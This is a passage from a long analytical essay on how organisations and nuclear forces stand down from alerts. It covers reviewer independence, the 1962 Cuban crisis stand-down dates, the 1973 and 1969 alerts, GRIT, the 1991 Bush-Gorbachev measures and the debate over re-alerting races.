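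The problem grows with the number of people who can raise an alarm. If 100 people can each raise one, and each has a one in a thousand chance of raising a false one on any day, there will be a false alarm on nearly one day in ten. The few people who can cancel alarms will have to deal with all of them. An organisation can keep alarms easy to raise and still limit the delay in cancelling them if it requires someone to examine each alarm within a fixed time and state in writing what must change before work resumes.

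### Where authority goes under pressure

An organisation chart shows who may lower an alert, but researchers who watched dangerous work up close found that people often follow a different arrangement. Rochlin and colleagues followed two aircraft carriers, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the sea trials of a third.

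People from many of the ship's units planned the next day's flying by arguing with each other, in person and by telephone, and a senior officer settled the matter only in the rare case of deadlock. The researchers had expected a ship run by rank and formal orders. One staff officer described the informal arrangements as "overlays" on the formal hierarchy, which applied at different times depending on the task. An officer might change roles many times in a day. The hierarchy stayed in the background but made the informal system possible, because everyone knew who would decide if they could not agree.

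Bigley and Roberts (2001) found something similar on land. They studied how one fire department used the incident command system and developed their explanation from that case. The system is very bureaucratic, with fixed roles and a strict chain of command, yet it produced flexible organisations. This was partly because authority could move to whoever had the relevant expertise, whatever their rank, while the commander kept formal control. The department could also add roles as an incident grew, move people between roles and switch to a new approach if the first one failed.

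Neither study shows that these habits prevent accidents. The researchers chose organisations with good reputations and did not compare them with bad ones. Rochlin and colleagues published in the Navy's journal, thanked the Navy for hosting them, and said that their exposure had been limited and their research was far from complete. Roberts later acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the early work had examined subunits, such as flight operations, that may not represent the whole organisation.

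Both studies also describe how authority moves towards experts in more detail than how it returns, although the return is the important part for a stand-down. Whoever is nearest the fire is usually the right person to order a retreat, but may know little about the rest of the front or where else the region needs its crews. If the switch back is informal, two people may each believe that the other is still in charge. The nuclear guidance avoids this by requiring a handover of authority before the emergency ends.

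### What another signature is worth

Suppose a proposal to stand down has a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of catching it. Three reviewers working independently would all miss it 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so at least one would catch it about 94 per cent of the time.

Reviewers are seldom that independent. If all three read the same report and the report leaves out the evidence of the flaw, none of them can find it. Let *d* be the chance that the report contains the evidence, and *v* the chance that a reviewer notices it if it is there. Then *n* reviewers catch the flaw with probability

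$$d \times \left[1 - (1 - v)^n\right]$$

A single reviewer catches 60 per cent in every row of this table, but the benefit of adding more varies enormously.

| Evidence is in the report (*d*) | Reviewer notices it (*v*) | One reviewer | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% | 94% | over 99% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Adding reviewers cannot raise the catch rate above *d*. Two reviewers with separate sources of evidence, each independently catching 60 per cent, would together catch 84 per cent, more than the ten reviewers in the second row.

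The Navy seems to have understood the need for independent checks. When a plane lands on a carrier, four engines control the cables that stop it, and each must be set for the plane's weight and speed. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so one team's mistake doesn't spread to the others. All four settings could still be wrong if the tower passed on the wrong information, so the Navy has independent checks there too. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 such landings without losing an aircraft to a reported setting error. By a rule of thumb, the true rate of such losses is probably below one in 80,000 landings.

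People may also take less care when they know that others will check, which Sagan has called "social shirking". If shirking cut each reviewer's chance of catching a flaw from 60 per cent to 25 per cent, three independent reviewers would together catch it 58 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one careful reviewer.

Reviewers also object to sound proposals. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so and any objection blocks the decision, three independent reviewers will block 27 per cent of the stand-downs that should go ahead.

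Reviews also take time. Three two-day reviews take six days in sequence and two in parallel. Suppose that one proposal in twenty has a serious flaw, and that going ahead with a flawed proposal would do as much harm as 1,000 days of alert. If the reviewers are independent, the second prevents expected harm equal to about 12 days of alert, the third about 5 and the fourth slightly less than 2. When reviews run in sequence, the third reviewer is therefore worth the two-day wait, but the fourth isn't quite. If the reviewers share a report, as in the second row of the table, even the third isn't worth the wait.

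Another advantage of parallel review is that nobody can rely on a colleague's approval before forming a view. If one reviewer finds a flaw, the others may have to review the corrected version, but this is a minor drawback when most proposals are sound.

### Dissent on the record

A reviewer can be useful without having a veto. The organisation can ask anyone who disagrees to write down their reasons, require the decision-maker to answer them, and then let the decision go ahead. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process, for example, an employee who won't endorse a document can attach an objection that stays with it through each stage of approval. When WHO's committee split over mpox in July 2022, WHO published the arguments of both sides.

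Written dissent can also make officials more reluctant to lower an alert. If an attack follows, investigators will first read any memo that warned against the stand-down. No one writes an equally damaging memo when an alert stays up too long, unless the rules require it. An organisation that records objections to lowering an alert should therefore also record objections to each renewal, with an estimate of what the extra weeks will cost and who will pay.

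All this requires that everyone know who makes the final decision. On the Deepwater Horizon in 2010, command was supposed to pass from the manager in charge of drilling to the ship's captain in an emergency. Coast Guard investigators found that this arrangement caused confusion as the rig burned. The 2013 rules require an offshore operator to identify one person with ultimate authority, even when several rigs or vessels are attached to each other. Everyone aboard must know who that person is at all times, including when the responsibility passes to someone else.

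## How did nuclear forces come down from past alerts?

On 22 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That evening the Joint Chiefs of Staff put almost all American forces on DEFCON 3 at the same hour. The forces came down from alert command by command over more than five weeks, and the first began to relax before the two governments had settled anything.

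### Cuba, 1962

The escalation during the Cuban Missile Crisis is easy to trace. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, sent a list of proposed measures to General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Taylor wrote "OK" next to nearly all of them. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* also describes the cable ordering the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to start readying its whole force at 1400 hours on 24 October. The naval blockade of Cuba, which Kennedy called a quarantine, took effect the same day, and SAC went to DEFCON 2.

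The stand-down from the Cuban Missile Crisis is less clearly documented than the build-up. Two commands wrote their own accounts within months: U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962) and McMullen, Volan and colleagues' *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*. Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) gives the fullest dates for SAC and the Pacific.

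| Date | What came down | Latest political step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Air forces in Europe let some aircraft return to training | None |
| 1 November | Pacific Command's nuclear-armed alert aircraft | On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to remove the missiles |
| 3 November | Air defence forces eased off within DEFCON 3 | The same |
| 20 or 21 November | SAC left DEFCON 2 | On 20 November Khrushchev agreed to remove his bombers and Kennedy announced the end of the quarantine |
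| 21 November | Soviet strategic rocket troops, by Moscow's account | The same |
| 24 November | Air forces in Europe returned to normal; SAC's dispersed B-47 bombers went home | The same |
| 27 November | SAC reached DEFCON 4, its usual level; air defence forces returned to normal, except in the division covering Florida | The same |
| 3 December | The Florida division | The same |

The entry for 27 October is unusual. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded American forces in Europe, had told his subordinates to avoid anything provocative, so the air force there prepared discreetly. On 23 October its wings stopped training so that mechanics could get 80 to 90 per cent of the aircraft ready. Four days later, units needed to keep only 70 per cent ready and could return any other ready aircraft to normal training.

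That same day, a Soviet crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. According to the National Security Archive, a Soviet submarine captain mistook American practice depth charges for an attack and came very close to firing a nuclear torpedo. These events gave no political reason to relax. When the commander of the Seventeenth Air Force cut the requirement again on the 29th, he said the purpose was to get aircraft through maintenance.

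By mid-November the strain was worse. General Truman Landon, who led the air forces in Europe, warned Norstad on the 14th that his pilots were losing their skill and that aircraft left on the ground were breaking down at an abnormal rate. Norstad asked him to hold the posture indefinitely or suggest something that would give equal readiness. Landon replied that he could not hold it indefinitely, and two days later Norstad approved his changes. Crews went back to the training ranges, which reduced constant readiness, but units arranged their flying and maintenance so that, much like a residual watch, they could assemble the nuclear strike force quickly if ordered.

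The air defence forces also lowered their readiness while staying at DEFCON 3. They graded readiness by letter within each DEFCON level, and on 3 November they went from Charlie to Bravo. According to McMullen and colleagues, some officers feared that the alert might last six months or a year. They expected a long period at Charlie to tire crews and mechanics enough to harm their work, but thought they could meet most requirements under Bravo. Bruce Blair's complaint that a government can rescind a DEFCON order but not adjust it therefore doesn't apply to these forces in 1962.

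Actual strength could also fall while the official alert level stayed the same. The squadrons in southern Florida were supposed to keep 60 interceptors there, but they averaged 49 in the first week and 35 in the twelve days to 23 November, because constant flying was wearing out the aircraft and their maintenance crews. Norris reports that the number of SAC long-range missiles ready fell from a peak of 182 on 3 November to 150 by the 20th, when the command was still at DEFCON 2, and attributes the changes in number partly to maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen.

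### Waiting for the Soviet bombers

SAC reached its greatest strength on 4 November, with 2,962 nuclear weapons, a week after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles. American officials had reasons not to relax on his promise alone. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated on 30 October that the Soviet forces would need about a week to dismantle their equipment and another to load it. On 3 November it still had no conclusive evidence that missiles were leaving Cuba. The Soviets had also sent 42 Il-28 bombers, and the agency thought they were still building up that force.

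On 6 November the Joint Staff, which does the planning for the Joint Chiefs, advised against relaxing the alert. The next day Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a paper suggesting that Washington could delay the end of the quarantine if the bombers stayed. From then on the alert served partly to put pressure on Moscow, a purpose with a different end point from guarding against an attack.

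Khrushchev gave way on 20 November and promised to remove the bombers within thirty days. Kennedy announced the end of the quarantine that evening without waiting for them to go. American ships had already counted the missiles leaving, so the stand-down relied on Khrushchev's promise only for the bombers.

The Americans were too cautious about the long-range missiles in Cuba and unaware of another danger. A Soviet ship carrying the missiles' warheads had left Cuba on 5 November, the day after SAC's alert peaked. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 for more than two weeks after that, although the missiles no longer had warheads. The warheads' departure could not reassure American officials, who had never confirmed that the warheads were in Cuba.

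Meanwhile, nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons stayed in Cuba until 1 December, at least ten days after SAC began to lower its alert. American analysts had spotted launchers that could fire some of them, but policymakers learned only in 1992 that the warheads had been there. Khrushchev had at first meant to leave these weapons in Cuba. Norris says he changed his mind because he came to doubt that Fidel Castro would be a responsible custodian. The American conditions did not require their removal. Those conditions covered missiles and bombers, which were convenient to check because aircraft could photograph them, but the photographs did not reveal the short-range warheads.

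Historians know much less about the Soviet Union's own alert. On 23 October Moscow announced that it had cancelled leave and was keeping rocket, air defence and submarine crews who were due for release. On 21 November it announced seven measures to reduce readiness, the first of which sent its strategic rocket troops back from full combat readiness to normal training. The timing makes this look like an exchange for the end of the quarantine, though both governments may just have been acting on the previous day's deal. Nobody has established how ready the rocket troops had been, so it is also hard to say how far their readiness fell.

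### Sorting out the dates

Published accounts give different dates for the end of Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) 1962 alert. Strategic Air Command (1991), in a history of its alert operations, says the command returned to normal on 20 November. Norris says it left DEFCON 2 on 21 November and reached DEFCON 4 on 27 November. Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, says the high alert lasted until 24 November. The Federation of American Scientists dates the step down to DEFCON 3 to "15 November 1965", although the surrounding passage is about 1962.

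The year is plainly a misprint, but even 15 November 1962 is doubtful, because the quarantine was still in force and the argument over the bombers was unresolved. Russell's *Cuban Missile Crisis* also gives the 15th as the end of the Air Force's operation, so the two dates may come from the same source. If SAC stood down on the 15th, it did so before the bomber deal, and its alert could not have helped to secure that deal in the final days.

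The dates fit best if SAC came down in two steps, leaving DEFCON 2 on the 20th or 21st and returning to normal on the 27th. The 20th and 21st may refer to the same order. Kennedy spoke on the 20th at 6 p.m. in Washington, which was 11 p.m. Greenwich time. Military messages used Greenwich time, so an order sent an hour after he began would have been dated the 21st. The 27th is also the date McMullen and colleagues give for almost all of the air defence forces. Norris says the dispersed B-47s went home on the 24th, which may explain why Burr gives that date.

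The air defence and European dates come from records made during the crisis or soon after it, and there is little reason to doubt them. SAC's dates are reconstructed from later accounts.

### Why the Sixth Fleet stayed up in 1973

In 1973 SAC was among the first American forces to return to normal, after being among the last in 1962. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and by the 24th Israeli troops had trapped an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. The US government feared that Soviet troops would fly in to relieve the trapped army, and put American forces worldwide at DEFCON 3. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SAC and the air defence command returned to normal on 26 October. American forces in Europe followed on the 31st, but the Sixth Fleet, in the Mediterranean, stayed on heightened alert until 17 November.

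SAC's alert was mainly a gesture. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted something sudden and dramatic enough to stop Moscow from intervening. On 25 October the United Nations Security Council agreed to send peacekeepers from countries other than the Soviet Union and the United States, and no Soviet troops landed in Egypt. That left little reason to keep bombers loaded in Guam or New Hampshire.

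The Sixth Fleet was already in danger before the DEFCON order. It was "nose to nose" with a Soviet squadron, Robert Rubel, then a young pilot on the carrier USS Independence, told Smithsonian magazine. He and other pilots circled above the Soviet ships and watched for the smoke of a missile launch, so they could report it before they died. The Soviet ships had long-range anti-ship missiles, and the Americans had nothing comparable. Whichever side fired first would have had a large advantage, so a captain could not safely relax just because diplomats had agreed on a text.

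The fleets separated in late October and tensions fell quickly, but the Sixth Fleet stayed at DEFCON 3 for more than two weeks longer, probably because its carriers were also guarding the American airlift of weapons to Israel. The airlift ended on 14 November, three days before the fleet returned to normal, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

If this is right, the commands came down at different speeds because they had gone up for different reasons. The alerts raised for short tasks also tended to happen during short crises. In Korea in August 1976, the confrontation behind the DEFCON 3 alert had mostly passed within three days, once soldiers had cut down the tree that the dispute began over. The worldwide alert of September 2001 was just as short.

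### A secret alert in 1969

In 1969, the US military held a readiness test under an order that required a return to normal by 25 October. Sagan and Suri write in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that President Richard Nixon ordered the alert to show leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam. He hoped they would believe him capable of anything, an idea he called his "madman theory".

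On 27 October SAC began sending armed B-52 bombers on long flights over Alaska. The test ended on 30 October, later than planned and without a public announcement. Nixon had let Hanoi know that he would take drastic measures if there was no progress by 1 November, but he took none when the deadline passed without progress.

It is uncertain how Moscow interpreted the end of the test. If Soviet officers took the test for an exercise, its quiet end would have confirmed their view. If they took it for a threat, they saw Nixon withdraw the threat with his demand unmet. In either case, the stand-down weakened the message the alert was supposed to send. Nixon could not easily repair this by explaining, because he would first have had to admit to the alert.

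In 1962 Khrushchev could at least connect what he gave up with what he got, because Kennedy had made ending the quarantine conditional on the removal of the bombers and announced its end on the day Khrushchev agreed to remove them. SAC's alert was less public. Realtime1960s' *Air Force missile crews went on maximum alert during Cuban crisis* dates the Pentagon's official summary of the alert to 29 November, two days after SAC was back to normal.

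### Accidents during the alerts

Scott Sagan studied nuclear alerts in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) and collected accidents that happened during them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The best known happened on 25 October 1962, when a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots running to their nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

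The next day SAC test-fired a missile from Vandenberg, a base in California, near other missiles that crews had fitted with nuclear warheads. SAC had scheduled the launch before the crisis, and nobody cancelled it. At Malmstrom in Montana, crews and contractors rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service with improvised wiring and bypassed some safeguards against an unauthorised launch. In 1973 mechanics repairing an alarm at Kincheloe, a bomber base in Michigan, set it off by mistake, and B-52 crews started their engines.

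These cases show that alerts created new ways for things to go wrong, but they don't give a rate. SAC had accidents in quiet years too, and nobody has a count of near misses in ordinary weeks to compare with them. Many of the known cases from 1962 fall in the last week of October. This may be because raising an alert is more dangerous than holding one, since crews were doing unfamiliar work in a hurry, or because historians have searched that week hardest.

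The risks continued after the settlement. On 11 November, two weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, an RB-47 reconnaissance plane crashed at MacDill air base in Florida and killed three men. In October, the air defence forces had sent 161 interceptors to 16 other airfields with nuclear weapons on board, the first time they had ever ordered such a flight. Some of those airfields were short of guards. When the crisis was over, the crews had to unload the weapons and bring the aircraft home. McMullen and colleagues, writing as official historians, call the safe outcome a cause for "heartfelt gratitude", which suggests they did not consider it routine.

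### Did anyone plan the end?

SAC had just spent about four weeks at DEFCON 2 when one participant in the air defence operation complained that all the plans assumed forces would go on higher alert and then either the crisis would end or the war would begin. "You can't maintain a DEFCON 2 for a 60-day period," he said. The plans made no provision for supplies, staff or maintenance during a long wait.

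The generators at the radar stations show what he meant. When the alert began, the Air Defense Command forbade major overhauls of its emergency generators so that all of them would be available. That was sensible for a week, but over several months it would have let them all wear out together. The air defence sector around San Francisco had a similar problem. It had stopped much of its training, cancelled its live exercises and put off technical inspections, which its officers could do for a while but not indefinitely.

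The Navy's transport ships are a partial exception. The Pentagon was holding passenger ships in New York, at $10,000 a day each, in case Kennedy decided to invade Cuba. On 6 November the Joint Staff's planners suggested keeping them until the 10th, reviewing the need on the 8th and every ten days after that. They probably proposed a review because the ships' daily cost was known. The decline in pilots' skills had no such figure attached, and Landon had to raise the matter himself.

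In 1962, commanders appear to have planned the end of the alert less than its start, at least in the forces whose records are open. This is less true of the 1969 test, which had an end date from the start but overran it. For 1973, the public dates show when the Sixth Fleet came down from alert, but not whether anyone had planned its return in advance.

In October 1962, nobody could have predicted when the stand-down would come, because it depended on Khrushchev. But commanders could have planned in advance how their forces would train, rest and repair aircraft during a long alert. Instead, Landon and Norstad had to settle this by telegram in the fourth week.

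## How can rivals stand down without exposing themselves?

Lowering a volcano's alert level does not affect the volcano, but lowering military readiness can change what a rival does. A government that stands down first may tempt its rival to attack. If it waits for the rival to go first, its weapons stay loaded and its forces dispersed, which can look like preparation for an attack. Each government may therefore have good reason to stay on alert even if both want the alert to end.

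Between rivals, unlike in the earlier formulas, the daily chance of an attack, *p*, depends partly on the decision to stand down. Standing down can lower *p*, because the rival has less to fear, or raise it, because an attack is more likely to succeed. Which effect is larger depends on how much an attacker would gain from surprise and how quickly each side would notice that the other had broken its word.

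### Which forces should come down first?

Nation (1986) studied this phase of a crisis in *Force stand-down and crisis termination*, written for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military. According to the abstract, he examined possible stand-down measures, America's ability to detect Soviet cheating and the Soviet Union's incentives to attack, and calculated the warhead levels that would result in different scenarios. He suggested that the Soviets were unlikely to cheat undetected, and that standing down strategic nuclear forces would have little military significance but might matter a great deal politically.

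The military half of this argument is plausible for the superpowers of the 1980s. Each had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines that the other could not reliably find. Either one would have gained little by secretly keeping a few dozen extra bombers loaded, because the other could still have destroyed it. The argument would not hold for rivals with small forces kept in the open.

Three years later Nation (1989), in *The utility of de-escalatory confidence-building measures*, compared individual steps and judged four of them viable:

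- bringing civilian leaders back from emergency locations
- ending interference with communications and with the satellites and other sensors that each side uses to monitor the other
- stopping civil defence measures
- returning bombers to their main bases in phases

None of these steps gives up much protection, and a rival can see most of them. Restoring the satellites' view is probably the best first step, because it makes every later one easier to check.

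A fuller summary of the same paper, RAND's *Utility of de-escalatory confidence-building measures*, also lists the steps Nation found less promising. He thought that zones closed to missile submarines would be hard to verify, and that standing down extra early-warning systems would bring little benefit and have potentially large drawbacks. Having fewer bombers on alert might make war seem less likely, he thought, but it would be difficult to verify and would leave the bombers more vulnerable, so it might have to wait until the last stage of a crisis.

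Satellites can count aircraft at a base but can't easily show how many minutes the crews need to take off. This is a likely reason to approve of sending bombers home but be wary of lowering their alert rate. Commanders under strain may not be able to follow Nation's order anyway, as the American air forces in Europe found in 1962.

### Small steps, announced in advance

Nation's list doesn't settle who should move first. The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed an answer in 1962, in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT, and thought of it as an arms race in reverse. One side starts without waiting for an agreement:

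1. It announces that it means to reduce tension and explains how both sides would benefit.
2. It announces each step before taking it, as part of the same plan.
3. It invites the rival to respond in some way, but doesn't demand a promise first.
4. It takes the step on the announced date, in a form that the rival can check.
5. If the rival does nothing, it carries on for a while with other small steps.
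6. If the rival responds, the next step is bigger. If the rival takes advantage, it retaliates just enough to undo the gain and then renews the offer.
7. At every stage it keeps enough force to make an attack on it disastrous for the attacker.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, so that no single area became dangerously weak. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a discussion of the strategy's theory, adds that no step should be so large that the rival cannot reciprocate. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* offers the strategy as an alternative to military escalation in Ukraine.

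A small calculation shows why the steps should be graduated. Suppose there is a chance *u* that the rival will exploit a one-sided stand-down, at a cost of *L*. A government that stands down all at once expects to lose *u* × *L*. If it divides the stand-down into *n* equal steps and stops as soon as the rival fails to match one, the rival is never more than one step ahead, so the expected loss falls to *uL/n*. But the government has to check the rival's response after each step before taking the next. If each check takes *w* days, and the daily cost of the alert, *h*, shrinks with every step, the total expected cost is

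$$\frac{uL}{n} + \frac{hw(n-1)}{2}$$

which is lowest when *n* is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2uL}{hw}}$$

In an invented example, the chance of exploitation is 5 per cent, the resulting loss is equivalent to 1,000 days of alert, and each check adds three days. Standing down in six steps is then best, with an expected total loss equivalent to about 16 days of alert, compared with 50 for standing down at once.

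The calculation assumes that the government finds out whether the rival has matched each step before taking the next. If checking is slow, *w* is large, and the government should take fewer and bigger steps or none at all. The calculation also assumes that being one step behind is only a fraction as harmful as being defenceless. This is roughly true of tanks and infantry, but much less true when nuclear stockpiles are near zero, because a handful of hidden warheads could then matter more than all the earlier reductions.

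### From the laboratory to governments

The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence on GRIT in 1978 and found that it broadly supported Osgood. Much of that evidence came from experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

In an experiment published in 1979, Lindskold had people play against a simulated partner in three blocks of trials. The partner followed GRIT for some people but not for others. Lindskold also tested three orders of play. In one, the partner moved first, so people could see that it had cooperated and exploit it without risk. From the second block on, people who faced GRIT cooperated more than the others in all three orders, including this one. They still did so in the third block, although the partner had by then stopped retaliating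 against exploitation.

This suggests that people respond to more than the fear of punishment, and it tests the situation that worries governments most, where one side has already exposed itself. But someone who trusts the wrong partner in a laboratory loses a few points and plays again, while a government may not get another chance. Players also see exactly what their partner did, whereas a government has to work it out from photographs and intercepted messages. And a government is made up of many people, some of whom may see a rival's concession as weakness or a trick.

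The usual example from outside the laboratory is the summer of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment". But the Cuban crisis had badly frightened both leaders, and they had been discussing a test ban for years, so they might have agreed on a ban without Osgood's method.

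### What Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991

The largest reciprocal stand-down of nuclear forces began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, replied eight days later.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic bombers | All off alert, with their weapons in storage | Not kept on alert, with their weapons in depots | Where the aircraft were, but not how quickly crews could arm them |
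| Long-range missiles on land | 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert | 503 missiles off alert | The later removal of missiles and silos, but hardly their alert state |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Off ships, submarines and naval aircraft | The same | Very little |

Bush acted unilaterally instead of negotiating first, arguing that talks on short-range weapons "would only perpetuate these systems". The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a few months later that the Soviets had reciprocated.

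Moving this quickly meant giving up verification. The two leaders had made political pledges, not a treaty, and the pledges gave neither side a right to inspect the other's depots. American officials later complained that Russia had not shown it had kept all its promises on short-range weapons, and outsiders had no way to check whether it had.

The sequence looks like Osgood's method, with a public announcement, an invitation to respond and enough force in reserve, except that the first step was not small. Moscow was also an unusual rival at that moment. Hardliners had failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the coup and its aftermath had changed the administration's thinking, and that he would not have advocated standing down the bombers even two years earlier. The administration hoped to use the Soviet Union's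 political turmoil and economic crisis to push for drastic cuts, and Gorbachev had strong reasons to agree.

Researchers disagree about how much the episode proves. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) point out that officials had warned about reversing such steps. Colin Powell, who later oversaw the change as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in 1989 that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later the weapons came off the ships, and none of the steps proved destabilising.

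*De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), written at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, counts much less of the stand-down as a precedent. It reserves the term "de-alerting" for weapons that a country keeps but makes slower to launch, so only the bombers and some of the naval cruise missiles qualify. The Minuteman II missiles were already due for destruction under an arms control treaty, so they could not have started a race to return to alert. Crews removed their launch controls, fitted safety switches within days and then took out the warheads and missiles. They removed the last missile in 1995, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Adjustments*.

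The bombers could stand down safely because submarines and other missiles stayed on alert. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, the general in charge of American strategic forces said in March 1998 that he still had a little over 2,300 warheads on alert. The 1991 measures are good evidence that a country can take part of its force off alert without starting a crisis, but weak evidence about taking all of it off.

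Later steps were smaller. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean day to day, a change that crews could reverse in minutes. American commanders accepted it as "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential" that would not affect deterrence or fighting. This fits Nation's view that a stand-down can be useful politically while changing little militarily. NATO went further with the aircraft it kept in Europe for nuclear bombing, which had once needed only minutes to get ready. By 1995 NATO measured that time in weeks, and from 2002 in months.

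### The re-alerting race

The main objection to taking more nuclear weapons off alert is that a crisis could set off a re-alerting race, in which rivals rush to put their weapons back on alert, each fearing that the other will finish first.

Bailey and Barish warn that a missile that can't launch quickly is easier to destroy on the ground, unless it is hidden or mobile. In a crisis, they argue, an enemy that expects the United States to re-alert its missiles therefore has a reason to attack before they are ready. Knowing this, Washington may hesitate to re-alert, which would leave its forces vulnerable for longer. Even in peacetime, each side would practise to re-alert faster than the other and might cut corners on safety, but crews that didn't practise would lose the ability to re-alert at all.

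Bailey and Barish also doubted that the benefits were large. Launching a missile takes several deliberate actions by several people, and they thought Russian controls were sound. Critics often cite January 1995, when Russia went on alert after mistaking a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. Bailey and Barish mention the view that the system worked as it should, since Russia's leaders raised readiness but didn't launch. To reduce the remaining risk, they preferred visits between officers, notice of satellite launches and a hotline between commanders.

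New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* helps to explain why supporters and sceptics of de-alerting fail to address each other's concerns. Supporters worry most about an unintended launch, so they want leaders to have more time to catch a mistake. Sceptics worry most about deliberate aggression, so they want an enemy to know that it cannot win by striking first.

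Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, replied for the advocates in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that the race is already a feature of forces on high alert. Kristensen and McKinzie make the same case with details from 2012. Four or five American missile submarines were on alert, and another four to six at sea could join them within days. Crews could also load the bombers in a few days. Russia could see much of this and would probably respond in kind. Kristensen and McKinzie call the objection a "straw man" because it assumes that today's forces have no plans to race.

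But in a race today, each side would be putting more weapons on alert while the ones already on alert protected it. If every weapon were off alert, the side that finished first might have the only usable force for hours or days. So this reply shows that high alert doesn't prevent a race, but not that a race would be equally dangerous in both cases.

### How bad would losing be?

Kristensen and McKinzie's second reply is more important because it deals with that case. They imagine two countries, red and blue, each with ten missiles in silos and ten warheads on each missile, all off alert. In a crisis both rush to make their missiles ready. Blue finishes first and fires two of its missiles, which is enough to put two warheads on each red silo. Each red missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, so the chance that blue destroys all ten is

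$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Blue still has 80 warheads, but there is a 40 per cent chance that red has at least one missile left, which could destroy ten blue cities. Kristensen and McKinzie conclude that striking first would be an unacceptable risk even for the winner of the race.

The result is sensitive to the accuracy of the attack and the size of the force.

| Chance of destroying each missile | At least one of 10 survives | At least one of 50 survives |
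|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% |

The table assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. A defect that made all of blue's warheads miss would help red, and an attack that cut red's communications could disable all of red's missiles at once.

Another problem is that the example compares a 40 per cent chance of disaster only with peace. A leader in a re-alerting race may think the real alternative is being attacked. If being hit first would be about as bad as suffering retaliation, striking first looks better once the leader thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to strike. A race raises that estimate on both sides, which is what Bailey and Barish fear. So the example shows that a surprise attack in calm conditions would be foolish, but it does not rule out an attack by a leader who is panicking.

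Real forces are much larger. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that if all strategic weapons had been off alert in 2012, a surprise attack would on average have left Russia with 37 warheads on missiles in silos and the United States with 88. Using an American defence department computer model, they found that 37 Russian warheads of 300 kilotons each could cause more than 115 million casualties in American cities. This is a better argument than the red and blue example, because no leader could sensibly hope to destroy every warhead when dozens are expected to survive. It also supports Nation's 1986 conclusion that a head start gives little advantage at such numbers.

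As a first step, they suggest removing the warheads from two-thirds of America's land-based missiles and from all of Russia's SS-19s, an older type. The warheads would go into monitored storage, so that putting them back would take days to weeks. The United States would go from 446 missiles on alert to 185, and Russia from 159 to 127. Each country would still have about 700 warheads on alert, and the two governments would gain experience of checking each other's work.

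### Designing against the race

Blair examined the engineering in more detail, and his options show that the danger of a slower launch can depend on where the parts are.

| Change | Time to reverse it | How well a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Drop quick-launch and massive-attack options from war plans, and remove targets from the missiles | Many hours for the targets, many days for the procedures | Poorly |
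| Set safety switches in the silos, and send submarines out without electronic devices fitted to their launch tubes | About a day | Modestly |
| Take warheads off missiles, but keep both nearby in separate silos or in separate tubes on the same submarine | Days to weeks | Well |
| Move the warheads into central depots on land | Weeks to months | Well, but the count would have to be exact |

Blair's opponents Bailey and Barish thought crews could reverse the safety switches within hours, and that even constant, intrusive surveillance could hardly verify them. But Blair expected a modest degree of verification that would build confidence over time.

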